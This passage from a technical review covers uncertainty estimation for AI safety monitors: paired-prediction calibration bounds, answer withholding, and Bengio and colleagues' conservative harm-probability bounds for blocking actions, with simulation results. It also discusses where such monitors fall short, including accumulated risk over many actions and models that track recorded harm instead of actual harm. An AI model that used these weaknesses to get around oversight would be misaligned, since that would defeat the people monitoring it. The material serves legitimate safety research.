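The two SNGP versions had the same accuracy and ordinary ECE on the original images, but the posterior variance was about ten times too small, while the estimate from pairs was almost exact. The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, but its estimate did not change. A posterior over the last layer describes uncertainty about that layer's weights, and this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate even if the network misses important patterns. Pair prediction measures the remaining error regardless of its source.

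A system can also use the method to decide which answers to withhold. If the pair model is calibrated, the probability that the true process would never give the answer $y$ is at most $1-C$, where $C=p(y\mid x)/p(y\mid y,x)$. To see this, let $t$ be the true probability of $y$, which varies among the inputs the model cannot tell apart. Calibration gives $\mathbb{E}\,t=p(y\mid x)$ and $\mathbb{E}[t^2]=p(y\mid x)\,p(y\mid y,x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\mathbb{E}\,t)^2\le\mathbb{E}[t^2]\;\mathbb{P}(t>0)$, so $\mathbb{P}(t>0)\ge C$. If a system answers only when $C$ is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers are ones the true process would never give.

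Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, such as that a given digit is even. They sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below $1-C$, as the bound predicts. Withholding answers based on this measure gave error rates similar to or lower than those from using the model's own probabilities or checking whether repeated answers agreed. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few exceeded 10,000 when the sampled statement was malformed. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend withholding answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

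Pairs are useful even when the model is badly calibrated. For yes-or-no answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to the same question, with true probability $t$ and any forecast $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y_1-q)(Y_2-q)\bigr]=(t-q)^2,$$

because the two answers are independent given the question. Averaging this product over held-out pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of the forecasts. For the fair coin that Bayesian averaging came to predict with probability 0.7, the average is 0.04, the square of the actual error of 0.2. The paper uses such products to widen the model's error estimates until they are valid with high probability, without any assumption about how the answers arise.

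Two independent answers to the same question are hard to get in monitoring. Two reviewers can judge the same transcript separately, but the method then measures the gap between the model and reviewers in general, including mistakes that many reviewers share. If every question has one definite answer, the two answers are always identical, $p(y\mid y,x)$ is 1, and the variance becomes $p(1-p)$, so collecting pairs adds nothing to an ordinary calibrated probability. All these guarantees also concern averages over questions like those in the training or calibration data, so they can fail on unfamiliar ones.

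### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues want a monitor that blocks an action unless the probability of harm is provably low. Their starting point is the lower limit on the true model's posterior weight, which stays above $\delta$ times its prior weight $w^*$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $h^*$ be the probability of harm under the true model and $\bar h$ the average over the posterior. The true model contributes its posterior weight times $h^*$ to this average, and the other models cannot contribute less than zero. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

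$$\bar h\ge\delta w^*h^*,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad h^*\le\frac{\bar h}{\delta w^*}.$$

If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound's denominator is 0.0005. To guarantee a harm probability under 1%, the averaged probability has to be under 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. If the averaged probability is 0.0005 or more, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

The paper gives tighter versions that examine the models separately. One replaces the average with the largest product of any one model's posterior weight and harm probability. Another ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of the models up to and including it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w^*$, the highest harm probability among the kept models is a valid bound with the same confidence.

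Suppose three models have posterior weights of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and give harm probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.3. The averaged probability is 0.00049. With $\delta w^*=0.0005$, the averaged bound is 98%, the bound from the largest product is 60%, and the bound from the most pessimistic plausible model is 30%. With a limit of 1%, all three bounds would block the action, almost entirely because of the model with a weight of 0.1%.

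Bengio and colleagues tested such rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions, each with an uncertain reward. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 candidate models with equal prior weights, so a 95% guarantee required $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The guarantee held at values that small, but the cautious rule blocked almost every action and earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as thresholding the averaged probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

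A limit on the risk of each action also lets the total risk build up. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. With a limit of 1% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions at the limit is almost certain to cause harm.

The bound also depends on which model counts as true. The paper compares a model that predicts whether harm occurs with one that predicts whether someone records harm. As long as the records are correct, both models fit the data equally well, so the data don't change their relative weights from the prior. The same is true of the two interpretations of a probe trained only on allies. A rule with a small enough $\alpha$ would keep both models and use the more pessimistic one.

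For a neural network with continuous weights, $w^*$ is zero, so this form of the bound guarantees nothing. Rounding the weights to a grid makes $w^*$ positive but hardly helps. A subspace posterior with five random numbers, each rounded to one of 256 equally probable values, has $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) settings. Even if one of them were exactly right, the averaged probability would have to be below $5\times10^{-16}$ to guarantee a harm probability under 1% with $\delta=0.05$.
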